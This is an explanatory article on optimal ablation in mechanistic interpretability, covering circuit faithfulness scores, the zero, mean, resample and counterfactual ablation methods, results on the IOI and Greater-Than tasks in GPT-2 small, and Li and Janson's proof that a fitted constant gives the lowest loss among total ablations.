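# Optimal ablation: fitting the values that replace removed components in circuit evaluation

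## Circuits, faithfulness scores and why removed parts need a replacement

Optimal ablation is a method for switching off parts of a neural network to find out what the remaining parts can do alone. Li and Janson (2024) proposed it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a trained network's internal computations to work out which algorithms it runs.

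Much of that research is about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, its discoverers claim, is enough to produce some behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. To test the claim, researchers disable, or ablate, everything outside the circuit, run the network on text that calls for the behaviour, and compare the output with that of the intact network. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit. Ablation is less simple than it sounds because the remaining components still compute with whatever replaces the missing ones.

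### A transformer as a graph

The networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a score called a logit for each token that could come next, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Circuit researchers have done much of their work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards and so practical to study component by component. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. At every position the model maintains a running vector called the residual stream. Each head and each MLP block takes the current vector as input and adds its own output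 to it. The input to any component is therefore the sum of the original token's embedding and the outputs of all the components before it.

Because the input is a sum, one can redraw the model without changing its computation, replacing the single stream that runs past all the components with a separate line from each component to every later one. Each line stands for one term of the later component's sum. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the factorized view and cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for it. The lines are the edges of a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, along with one node for the input and one for the output.

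Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is large partly because each attention head uses its input in three ways, as queries, keys and values, and each use gets its own edge. Queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies. Edges between heads alone come to 28,512, since there are 66 pairs of layers, 144 pairs of heads for each, and three edges per pair of heads. The count depends more on a model's number of layers and heads than on its number of parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives about 10,000 edges for Pythia-1b, an openly available model with a billion parameters, and 81,000 for the smaller Pythia-410m, which has more layers and heads.

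A circuit is a subset of the graph's edges, together with the nodes at their ends. The nodes can be as small as single neurons or as large as whole layers, but researchers commonly compromise by using attention heads and MLP blocks.

### Removing a node, removing an edge

In GPT-2 small, for example, the output of the second-to-last layer's MLP block (MLP 10, counting from zero) goes to the heads and MLP block of the last layer, and also directly to the final output. Ablating this node means replacing its output everywhere. This also changes the last layer's outputs, so the change in the final prediction combines the node's direct effect with its effects through the last layer.

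Ablating an edge is more precise. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, use this same block as their example. They replace only the copy of its output that goes directly to the logits, while the last layer still receives the real output. If the prediction changes, the direct connection is responsible. Ablating every edge that leaves a node, with the same substitute on each, is equivalent to ablating the node, so edge ablation can do everything node ablation can, but it takes more computing time.

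Removing a component always means replacing its output with another value. Component outputs are added together, so leaving one out gives the same total as replacing it with a vector of zeros, which the component may never produce.

Suppose that one coordinate of a head's output always lies between 4 and 6, and that the useful information is whether it falls above or below 5. After training, a later MLP block subtracts 5 and uses the remainder, which lies between −1 and 1. If the head's output is replaced with zero, the remainder becomes −5. The block was never trained on such a value, so its output could be almost anything, and the network's prediction may collapse for reasons that have little to do with the one bit of information the head was carrying. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) warn that later nodes may rely on a component's average activation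 as a built-in constant, and they report that replacement by zero gave noisy results.

Training the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, would make zero work roughly as a sign that a component is absent. But Li and Janson point out that retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and probably one that is harder to interpret, because dropout encourages spreading the same computation over many components.

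Every test of a circuit involves a replacement value. Researchers have used zeros, the component's average over a dataset, and its activation on other text, either random or carefully matched. Optimal ablation uses a constant fitted by an optimizer.

### The two test tasks

Wang and colleagues introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. A natural measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name gets only 49% of the total probability on average, and most of the rest goes to words other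 than the two names. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

Greater-Than comes from Hanna and colleagues. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two digits above 32 make a sensible ending. Because there are so many right answers, they measure the total probability on all the later years minus the total on the others, rather than a difference between two logits. GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on this measure. Their circuit consists of a few attention heads, which pick out the start year, and the last four MLP blocks, which raise the probability of the years after it. When the circuit is kept intact and the rest of the model runs on prompts whose start year ends in "01", the score is 72.7%, about 89% of the original.

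Both tasks are artificial and narrow, but they are useful because people have already worked out detailed circuits for them by hand, and the circuits that automated methods find can be compared with these.

### Two ways to score a circuit

The ablation loss gap, written Δ, measures how far the ablated network's predictions drift from those of the full network. Write N(x) for the full network's probabilities on prompt x, and C(x; a) for the probabilities when only circuit C is intact and the replacement values a stand in for everything else. Then

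Δ(C, a) = average over x of KL( N(x) ‖ C(x; a) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance from one probability distribution p to another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens t of p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

In a small example, "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens. On one prompt, the full network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the circuit gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.2301 − 0.1386, which is about 0.092. If the circuit matches the network on a second prompt, its divergence on that prompt is 0, and Δ, the average over the two prompts, is about 0.046.

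The measure penalizes confident error much more than ignorance. Li and Janson give the example of a network that is certain of one of two labels. A circuit that splits its probability evenly between them incurs a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, while one that is certain of the wrong label incurs an infinite loss. This matters for ablation because a badly chosen replacement value can make a circuit confidently wrong when it would otherwise have been uncertain.

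A circuit is compared with the full network's predictions rather than with the correct answers, partly because it could score higher than the full network on correct answers by leaving out parts that lower the score. Wang and colleagues found heads in the IOI circuit that systematically push the prediction away from the right name. Dropping them would improve the logit difference but give a worse account of what GPT-2 small does. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also gives a practical reason, which is that the divergence applies to any next-token task without the need to specify which tokens count as right and wrong.

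The other common score is the recovered fraction. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a task measure, usually the logit difference, N is the full network, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", in which every component is ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit on m, and 1 if it equals the full network.

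The IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full network. Wang and colleagues divide the first number by the second and report 87%. The formula for f also subtracts a baseline, the empty circuit's logit difference, from both numbers. If that baseline were 0.50 (an invented figure), f would be (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50), or 0.85.

The recovered fraction is easier to interpret than Δ, since it's hard to tell whether a divergence of 0.2 is large, but it can hide errors on individual prompts. If a circuit gave a logit difference of 0 on half the prompts and 7.12 on the other half, its average would be 3.56 and f would be a perfect 1, although it matched the network on no prompt. Divergences can't cancel this way because they are never negative. When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit prompt by prompt, using a plain percentage of logit difference recovered,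 the average was respectable but the scores varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The logit difference also leaves out the other words, which hold about half the probability on IOI.

### Searching for a circuit, and what the search minimizes

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and with 32,491 edges there are 2 to the power 32,491 candidate subsets. Automated circuit discovery treats the job as an optimization problem: choose the circuit C that minimizes

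Δ(C, a) + R(C)

where R is a penalty on size. Without the penalty the whole network would win, with Δ equal to zero. In its simplest form R is a constant λ times the number of edges, so that λ acts as a price. At λ = 0.001, a circuit with 400 edges and a Δ of 0.20 costs 0.60, while one with 300 edges and a Δ of 0.25 costs 0.55, and the smaller circuit wins. At a tenth of that price the larger one does. Li and Janson add a second term that favours circuits running through fewer nodes, on the grounds that such circuits would be easier to fit together into an account of the whole model.

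Search algorithms differ a good deal in procedure, but their criteria have stayed much the same. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains on a KL term, a task term and a sparsity penalty. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* removes an edge if doing so keeps the divergence from the full network below a threshold. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores edges by their estimated effect on the same divergence.

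Papers choose different values for a, often stating the choice in a single sentence of the experimental set-up. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) puts zeros on the removed edges by default, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses activations from other inputs. The choice affects the quantity that the search minimizes, because Δ depends on a. In the earlier example, the circuit gave "Mary" 0.6 and the divergence was 0.092. If a different replacement value led the same circuit to give both names 0.5, the divergence would be 0.193, about twice as large, with no change to the circuit's edges. The replacement value can also change which circuit the search selects. If a new value raised the Δ of the 300-edge circuit above from 0.25 to 0.35 and left the other circuit's Δ unchanged, then at λ = 0.001 the search would select the 400-edge circuit.

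The replacement value also affects f by setting the baseline m(∅). If the IOI circuit's logit difference stays at 3.10 but the hypothetical baseline moves from 0.50 to −0.50, f rises from 0.85 to 0.89.

Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for the IOI circuit. The original 87% came from replacing whole nodes with averages at particular token positions. When they ablated edges instead, the median score went well over 100%. Activations from other prompts gave lower scores than averages did, and some combinations of settings gave scores below zero. They concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task", and demonstrated this in a miniature transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. The only useful information one of its edges carries is each token's position, which is the same for every text. Replacing that edge's activation with one from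 another text changes nothing, so the smallest faithful circuit leaves the edge out. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, so the circuit must include the edge. Even when the program is fully known, the correct circuit depends on the replacement value.

The choice of replacement value can therefore raise or lower a circuit's score without any change to the circuit. Li and Janson set this value by optimization too, using the constant that minimizes Δ.

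## How zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation work

Before optimal ablation, researchers mostly chose replacement values in one of four ways. A(x) denotes a component's activation when the network runs on prompt x.

| Method | What replaces A(x) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | total |
| Mean ablation | the average of A(X′) over the prompts X′ in a dataset | total |
| Resample ablation | A(X′) for one randomly chosen prompt X′ from the dataset | total |
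| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a partner prompt that differs from x only in the task-relevant tokens | partial |

The last column uses Li and Janson's distinction between total and partial ablation. In a total ablation, the replacement value is statistically independent of x. It can be random, as in resampling, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the current prompt. In a partial ablation, the value may depend on x. Counterfactual ablation is partial because each prompt has its own partner, so the replacement still carries some information about the prompt. Adding random noise to A(x) is also partial, because the result still includes the original activation.

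### Zero and mean ablation

In the earlier example, a later block subtracts 5 from a head's output. Suppose the head outputs 6 on the half of the prompts where the right name is Mary, and 4 on the half where it is John. The block multiplies the result, 1 or −1, by 2.2 to get the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so the full network gives the right name a probability of 0.9.

Replacing the head's output with zero makes the remainder −5 and the logit difference −11. The network now assigns almost all probability to "John" on every prompt, and the ablation loss gap Δ is about 5.2. Zero is an arbitrary point on this head's scale, and in this example it shifts the prediction strongly toward "John".

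The mean is 5, which leaves a remainder of 0 and gives each name a probability of one half. Δ falls to 0.37. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean slightly more principled than zero because a zero activation has no special meaning. But the head never outputs 5, and the mean works well in the example only because the block's response is linear. A real MLP block is nonlinear, and training it on remainders of 1 and −1 does little to determine its output at 0.

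Zero ablation erases everything the component contributes, while mean ablation erases only what varies across the dataset. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs a name. The name varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging erases which name it is but keeps the information that the output is a name.

Which information is constant depends on the dataset. Every IOI prompt repeats one of the names, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that there is a duplicate, which the circuit is supposed to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They also took a separate average for each of their 15 sentence templates to keep the grammar intact, because the word at a given position can be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

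Averaging by template makes the ablation partial under Li and Janson's definition, because the replacement value depends on the current prompt's template. The value doesn't depend on the names, so retaining the template information is probably harmless for IOI. But "mean ablation" may erase quite different information in different papers.

### Resampling and causal scrubbing

With resample ablation, the head in the example outputs its value from some other prompt, which is 6 or 4 with equal probability. Half the time this is the right value and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the network assigns probability 0.9 to the wrong name, for a loss of 1.76. The average loss is 0.88, more than twice that of mean ablation, although both methods remove the same information about the current prompt. Resampling does worse because it inserts the other prompt's answer, a kind of damage Li and Janson call spoofing.

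The best-known argument for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of how a network works, including what each part computes. In one example, the network takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D checks whether either check is true. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

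If the hypothesis is right, swapping certain activations shouldn't hurt the network's performance. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making every swap the hypothesis allows, and the experimenter then checks whether the network performs as well as before. A plain circuit claim only lists the parts that matter, so it allows fewer kinds of swap. It doesn't specify which inputs are interchangeable for A, but it does imply that activations outside the circuit can come from a random input, and resample ablation tests this by making those swaps.

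Redwood Research chose resampling over zeros and means after asking what it would mean for a component not to matter. A reasonable answer is that later components may need its activation to have the usual range and spread, but don't need it to match the current input. Resampling tests this directly, because over many inputs it preserves the distribution of the component's activations and removes only their connection to the current input. The stricter claim that the network never uses the activation would imply that one could replace it with an enormous number without disrupting the network, which nobody expects of a real one.

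Replacing the component with a constant tests a slightly different network. Redwood Research list three problems with this: the constant can take the network off-distribution, it can shift performance in unpredictable directions, and it removes natural variation. As an example of the third problem, suppose a component adds random jitter to the prediction that the network never learned to cancel. Resampling keeps this jitter, but replacing the component with its mean removes it, so the ablated network may get more answers right than the original.

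This is a good argument against treating a constant as a neutral choice. But resampling preserves only the distribution of what it replaces. In the example above, a 4 from a John prompt may be combined with intact components that carry information about Mary, a combination the network may never have had to process. The experimenter also has to decide how many prompts to draw from. In causal scrubbing, the unimportant inputs to any one component all come from the same random prompt, while different components get different draws. Taking everything from a single prompt, instead of drawing each part separately, would keep the removed parts consistent with one another. Researchers call all of these "resample ablation".

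### Counterfactual pairs and the advice on patching

Counterfactual ablation is meant to reduce such conflicts by using a similar sentence as the other prompt. For Greater-Than, the other prompt is one whose start year ends in "01". For IOI, it is usually the same sentence with three random names. Most of the words are the same, so most of the information in the replacement matches the information in the rest of the network.

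Activation patching copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. Its main advantage is control over what the experiment changes. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the network completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the network represents the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Setting a component's activations to zero would disturb both, along with everything else the component carries.

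The pairing therefore determines what the experiment can detect. In the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer, but a name still appears twice, so patching won't reveal components that only detect the duplication. Replacing it with "Alice" removes the duplication, so patching reveals those components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these during exploration, to find out what each component does. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend replacing all the names, so that everything the circuit is supposed to track varies.

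Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. The first adds strong random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. The second swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored each component's activation from the original prompt, one component at a time, and measured how far this moved the model's output back toward the right answer.

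Noise and token swaps often picked out different components. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak under token swaps, which hardly stood out. On IOI, the two methods picked out different sets of heads.

Zhang and Nanda also looked for an explanation inside the network. On normal IOI prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence (Wang and colleagues call them Name Movers) gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a token swap, they showed the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 going to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the Name Movers brought back the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Noise apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the names.

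Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They recommend swapping tokens wherever possible and using noise when the tokens don't line up, and they extend their concern about off-distribution inputs to ablation in general. But they did not test zero or mean ablation, and they only patched clean activations into corrupted runs, whereas circuit tests usually patch corrupted activations into clean runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give broader advice based on their own experience with the technique. They recommend patching from a corrupted prompt instead of ablating in most situations. The two-prompt design is now standard enough that *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, uses it to introduce patching.

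Counterfactual ablation requires the two prompts to line up token by token, because the network computes a separate activation at each position. If one name takes two tokens and its replacement takes one, every later word shifts by a position, and the activation for "gave" replaces the one for "John". Someone also has to design the prompt pairs by hand for each task. This is easy for names and years but, as Li and Janson point out, may be impossible for more general behaviours. An ordinary paragraph of web text, for example, has no obvious neutral counterpart.

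It is also unclear how much of the original prompt's information the partner prompt keeps. In Greater-Than, changing "1732" to "1701" leaves the century and the rest of the sentence in place, so an ablated component still supplies that information. This is often deliberate, since the experimenter only wants to remove the start year. But a low loss then doesn't prove that the ablated components were doing nothing useful on that prompt.

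A partner prompt can also insert a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced every component in the model with its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a partner prompt, which always named an athlete from a different sport, the model was right 0% of the time because those activations supplied a specific wrong answer.

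### Six choices and the scores they produce

The replacement value is only one of the decisions behind a faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues list six.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | attention heads and MLP blocks; heads split into queries, keys and values; neurons; finer features |
| Component | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | zero, mean, noise, or activations from another prompt |
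| Token positions | all positions, or only particular ones |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | the circuit itself, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

A test measures different things depending on which components it changes and whether it ablates them in a normal run or restores them in a corrupted one. To see whether a circuit is sufficient, one can run the normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components to their normal activations. The two tests differ because in the second, the restored components send their normal output along all their connections, including ones that the circuit leaves out.

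The direction of patching also affects which components a search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that needs input from both A and B. Corrupting either one in a normal run breaks C, which reveals that both matter, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect, so a search would miss them. If C can work with either A or B alone, only restoring reveals them. A similar redundancy occurs in the IOI circuit, where backup heads partly compensate when the main Name Movers fail, making the Name Movers look less important than they are.

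On the IOI circuit, switching from ablating nodes to ablating edges raised the published score of 87% to a median well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit scores the right name above the wrong one by a larger margin than the whole network does. This is a problem for the circuit because the edge test matches how Wang and colleagues specified it, as a set of edges at particular positions. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and some settings gave results below 0%, which means the circuit scores the wrong name higher.

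Replacing the means with activations from individual prompts lowered scores, and the drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Miller and colleagues call this resample ablation, but their replacement prompts used the same sentence templates as the originals with three different names, which is close to what Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. The result therefore compares an average over matched prompts with a single matched prompt, and doesn't test activations from unrelated text. The lower scores fit the earlier example, in which a single prompt gives a value that favors a particular, possibly wrong answer, while averaging gives one that doesn't favor any.

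The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues computed the mean over more prompts, probably because an average of a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names. Wang and colleagues had used around seven prompts per template. Prompts that repeat the first name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") scored consistently higher than those that repeat the second.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the network and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues calculated percentages first and got substantially higher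 scores for the same circuit.

Scoring circuits by percentage also explains some of the extreme results on individual prompts. If the full network's logit difference between the names is only 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 20,000%. An outlier like that may be due more to the tiny denominator than to the circuit. But outliers don't account for the whole spread, since the middle half of the prompts alone covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

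Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model, and its edge-level score was much higher with mean activations than with activations from other prompts. Its score fell sharply when it was restricted to the token positions its discoverers had named, so it apparently relied heavily on positions they had left out. The other was the sports circuit, which scored 0% with activations from partner prompts. Miller and colleagues don't count this against the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact rather than to isolate a complete circuit.

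### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network like GPT-2, so it's hard to say which of these scores is right. Miller and colleagues avoided that problem by using two compiled transformers. The one described earlier, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

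The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP block, but the program uses only the first MLP block and the second head. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the second head. It carries a combined encoding of each character and its position, but the program uses only the position from this edge. Presumably the head needs the position to tell which characters come earlier in the string.

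Resample ablation replaces this edge's value with its value on another string, such as z, w, w, y, x. At the third position, the edge then carries "w, third" instead of "z, third". The head doesn't use the letter and still receives "third", so the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation removes "third" as well as the letter, so the circuit fails without it.

Mean ablation would preserve "third" if it used a separate mean for each position, because every string has the same position information there. A single mean over all positions would mix them together and remove the position information the head uses.

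This had already affected how researchers judged search algorithms. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three algorithms on the same compiled models, and defined the correct circuit as the edges that the model needs under zero ablation. But the algorithms searched for circuits using resampling or an approximation of it, which gives no reason to keep an edge that carries only position. They failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit in full. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and changed two of the algorithms to ablate edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly on both models.

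These models are tiny, and a compiler separates position from content more cleanly than training probably would. Still, whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task, which can't be determined from the prompts alone.

### Whether one replacement value can be correct

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the network output a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is only how the network picks the right name, given that it will output one. They see no general answer for which replacement value to use, but they think some other choices have a right answer. A circuit that consists of edges calls for edge ablation, and one with specified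 token positions calls for ablation at those positions.

A replacement value can still be correct for a specific question. Redwood Research define precisely what it means for a component not to matter, and resampling follows from that definition. Li and Janson instead ask how well the network could do on the task without any information from the component. This question has a definite answer for a given dataset and loss measure, because some value gives the lowest loss.

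The researcher still has to choose the dataset, which determines what counts as part of the task. Every IOI prompt should be completed with a name, so a constant fitted to IOI prompts can make names more likely in general, and the circuit need not include the components that normally do this. In this respect, optimal ablation resembles mean ablation more than zero ablation. In the X-Proportion model, the researcher must similarly decide whether to fit a separate constant at each position, because only separate constants could supply the position information and make the disputed edge unnecessary.

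## Choosing the constant that minimizes the loss: definition, argument and proof

Li and Janson justify their replacement value by first asking what an ablation is supposed to measure. Their answer is the best the model could have done on a task without the component, where a task is a distribution of prompts, such as all IOI sentences. They argue for optimal ablation by examining each part of this definition in turn.

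### Four requirements in one question

"How well the model does on the task" is the ablation loss gap Δ, measured against the full network's predictions rather than the correct answers. Li and Janson add that this choice gives a stable estimate from fewer prompts, because it compares two whole probability distributions, whereas a text supplies only one actual next token per prompt. Scoring against the correct answers would also miss any part of the network that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average.

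The phrase "could the model have done" means that the experimenter may change only the component's value, while the weights and the rest of the computation stay as they were. Statisticians who study variable importance often ask how well the best possible predictor could do without some variable, and they may train new models on the remaining variables to find out. The results give information about the task, but they don't show how much an existing network uses the variable.

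"Without this component" means that the replacement value carries no information about the current prompt, as in any total ablation.

The argument for "at best" compares two ablations that both remove everything the component conveyed about the prompt, but one raises the loss more than the other. The missing information can't explain the difference, because both ablations remove it. Li and Janson conclude that the ablation with the smaller loss better measures what the component contributed, and that the best measure is the smallest loss any total ablation can reach.

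Zero, mean and resample ablation can all meet every requirement except "at best", so the argument for optimal ablation depends mostly on whether we accept that requirement.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. It can remove information about the prompt that later computation would have used, which they call deletion, or it can insert information that does harm, which they call spoofing.

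Spoofing takes two forms. The inserted information may be false, so that the network processes the prompt as if it were a different one, as happened in the earlier example when resampling inserted another prompt's answer. The inserted information may also contradict what the intact components carry. For example, if one component's output indicates that a sentence is about a city while the others indicate an athlete, later layers receive a combination that no training text produced, so training has not prepared them to respond sensibly.

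A well-behaved network should spread its probability across the possible answers when an ablation only deletes information. If the ablation also inserts false information, the network can assign high probability to a wrong answer, which KL divergence penalizes much more heavily.

This distinction replaces the more familiar worry that ablation produces off-distribution activations. That worry comes from research on input features. If we blank out part of a photograph to test whether an image classifier relies on it, the resulting image is unlike any in the training data, and the classifier's response may mean little. One remedy is to fill the gap with something plausible given the rest of the image, for example by predicting a pixel from the patch around it.

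The remedy doesn't work well inside a network. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination of values that never arises in normal operation. A replacement that did fit the other neurons would be close to the original value, so it would remove almost nothing.

Li and Janson therefore drop the requirement that activations look natural. They argue that an unnatural value does no harm if later computation handles it just as it would have handled the original, and that even an ordinary value can do harm if it belongs to another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda care more about staying close to normal activations. They say patching from a second prompt has the secondary advantage that it tends to disturb the network less than using zeros or means.

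### The definition and the proof

For any constant a, let g(a) be the ablation loss gap when a replaces the component's activation on every prompt. The optimal constant a* minimizes g(a), and the resulting gap is Δ_opt = g(a*). There is no formula for a*, so in practice an optimizer searches for it.

In Li and Janson's conference slides, a diagram of a related experiment shows "France" replaced by a "generic country". Ideally, the constant would similarly keep what all the prompts have in common, here that the subject is a country, without indicating any particular country.

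Earlier methods also fitted constants, but for other purposes. Some methods for shrinking networks scale a block's output toward zero while training a constant to add to it, so a fully pruned block outputs only the constant. One method for finding the important words in a text learns a substitute for the words it masks. It fits a new substitute to each text, so the substitute can carry information about the words it replaces. Optimal ablation prevents this by fitting one constant to the whole dataset.

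Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap than Δ_opt. The proof is short:

1. Take any total ablation. It draws a replacement value at random, without regard to the prompt. (Zero and mean ablation are special cases that draw the same value every time.)
2. Look only at the occasions when it draws one particular value, a. Because the draw ignores the prompt, the prompts on those occasions are a fair sample of all prompts, and the average loss on them is g(a).
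3. The ablation's overall loss is therefore an average of g(a) over the values it draws, weighted by how often it draws each one.
4. By definition, g(a) is never below g(a*). An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is also at least g(a*).

For every random replacement, some constant does at least as well, so it is enough to consider constants. The proof also works for whole circuits, where a is a list with one entry for each removed component and g(a) is the loss with all these entries in place. The theorem covers resample ablation whether all entries come from one random prompt or each comes from a separately drawn prompt.

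Step 2 fails for partial ablations. When the replacement depends on the prompt, a given value is used only on certain prompts, and the loss on those may be well below g(a). In the extreme case, replacing an activation with itself doesn't increase the loss at all. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that optimal ablation will give a lower loss than counterfactual ablation.

The theorem also concerns the exact minimum over every value the component could take. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson use one constant for nearly all token positions, while their mean ablation uses a separate average for each position. A single repeated constant cannot reproduce a list of different averages, so the theorem does not guarantee that the constant will give a lower loss, and the cases where it does are experimental findings.

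### A component with two values

The differences show up in an invented example where a component outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and nothing else in the network distinguishes the two halves. The only possible answers are "Mary" and "John". The table gives the network's output for four values of the component, and the ablation loss gap when each value replaces the component's output on every prompt. Losses are computed with natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

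| Value of the component | Probability of "Mary" | Gap as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.88 |

The component's mean is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. With the component's value set to 0, the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.99 on every prompt. On the prompts where the full network gives "Mary" 0.9, the loss is 0.14. On the others, the full network gives "John" 0.9 and the ablated network gives it 0.01, so the loss is 3.82. The average loss is 1.98.

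Resampling draws +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it reverses the prediction half the time and raises the loss by 0.88 on average, the same as for the earlier head that outputs 6 or 4. As step 3 of the proof requires, this increase is the average of the gaps for the constants +1 and −1. Those two gaps happen to be equal here.

The constant −0.5 makes the network give each name a probability of one half. The loss on every prompt is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

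No other constant gives a lower loss. With a constant in place, this network must give the same probabilities on every prompt. The distribution with the smallest average divergence from a set of distributions is their average, and the average of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of 0.37 is therefore due to deletion alone, and any network deprived of this information would have an average divergence at least that large. The additional 1.61 under mean ablation and 0.51 under resampling come from the replacement values.

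The component never outputs −0.5 or 0 in normal operation, yet one of these values raises the loss more than five times as much as the other. Resampling uses only values that do occur, but it raises the loss more than −0.5 does because half of those values are false for the current prompt. In this example, then, whether a value is natural doesn't help predict how much it raises the loss.

However, the network just happens to give a neutral output at −0.5. Training did not make that value mean "unknown". The optimizer finds it because a neutral output has a low loss, and it would just as readily find a value that lowered the loss through some other effect.

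Even the best constant can leave some spoofing. Suppose the network's output is neutral when the constant is −0.5 on one sentence template and +0.5 on another, so no single constant is neutral on both. If the best compromise gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 on one template and 0.2 on the other, the gap is 0.59. Deletion still accounts for 0.37 of that gap, and the other 0.22 is spoofing.

### When the best constant is the mean

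The mean is a natural best guess for a component's value because, of all constants, it has the smallest average squared distance from the component's activations. Δ instead measures how far apart the network's outputs are. Li and Janson show that minimizing either quantity gives the same constant when the loss is squared error, the later computation is linear, and one further condition holds.

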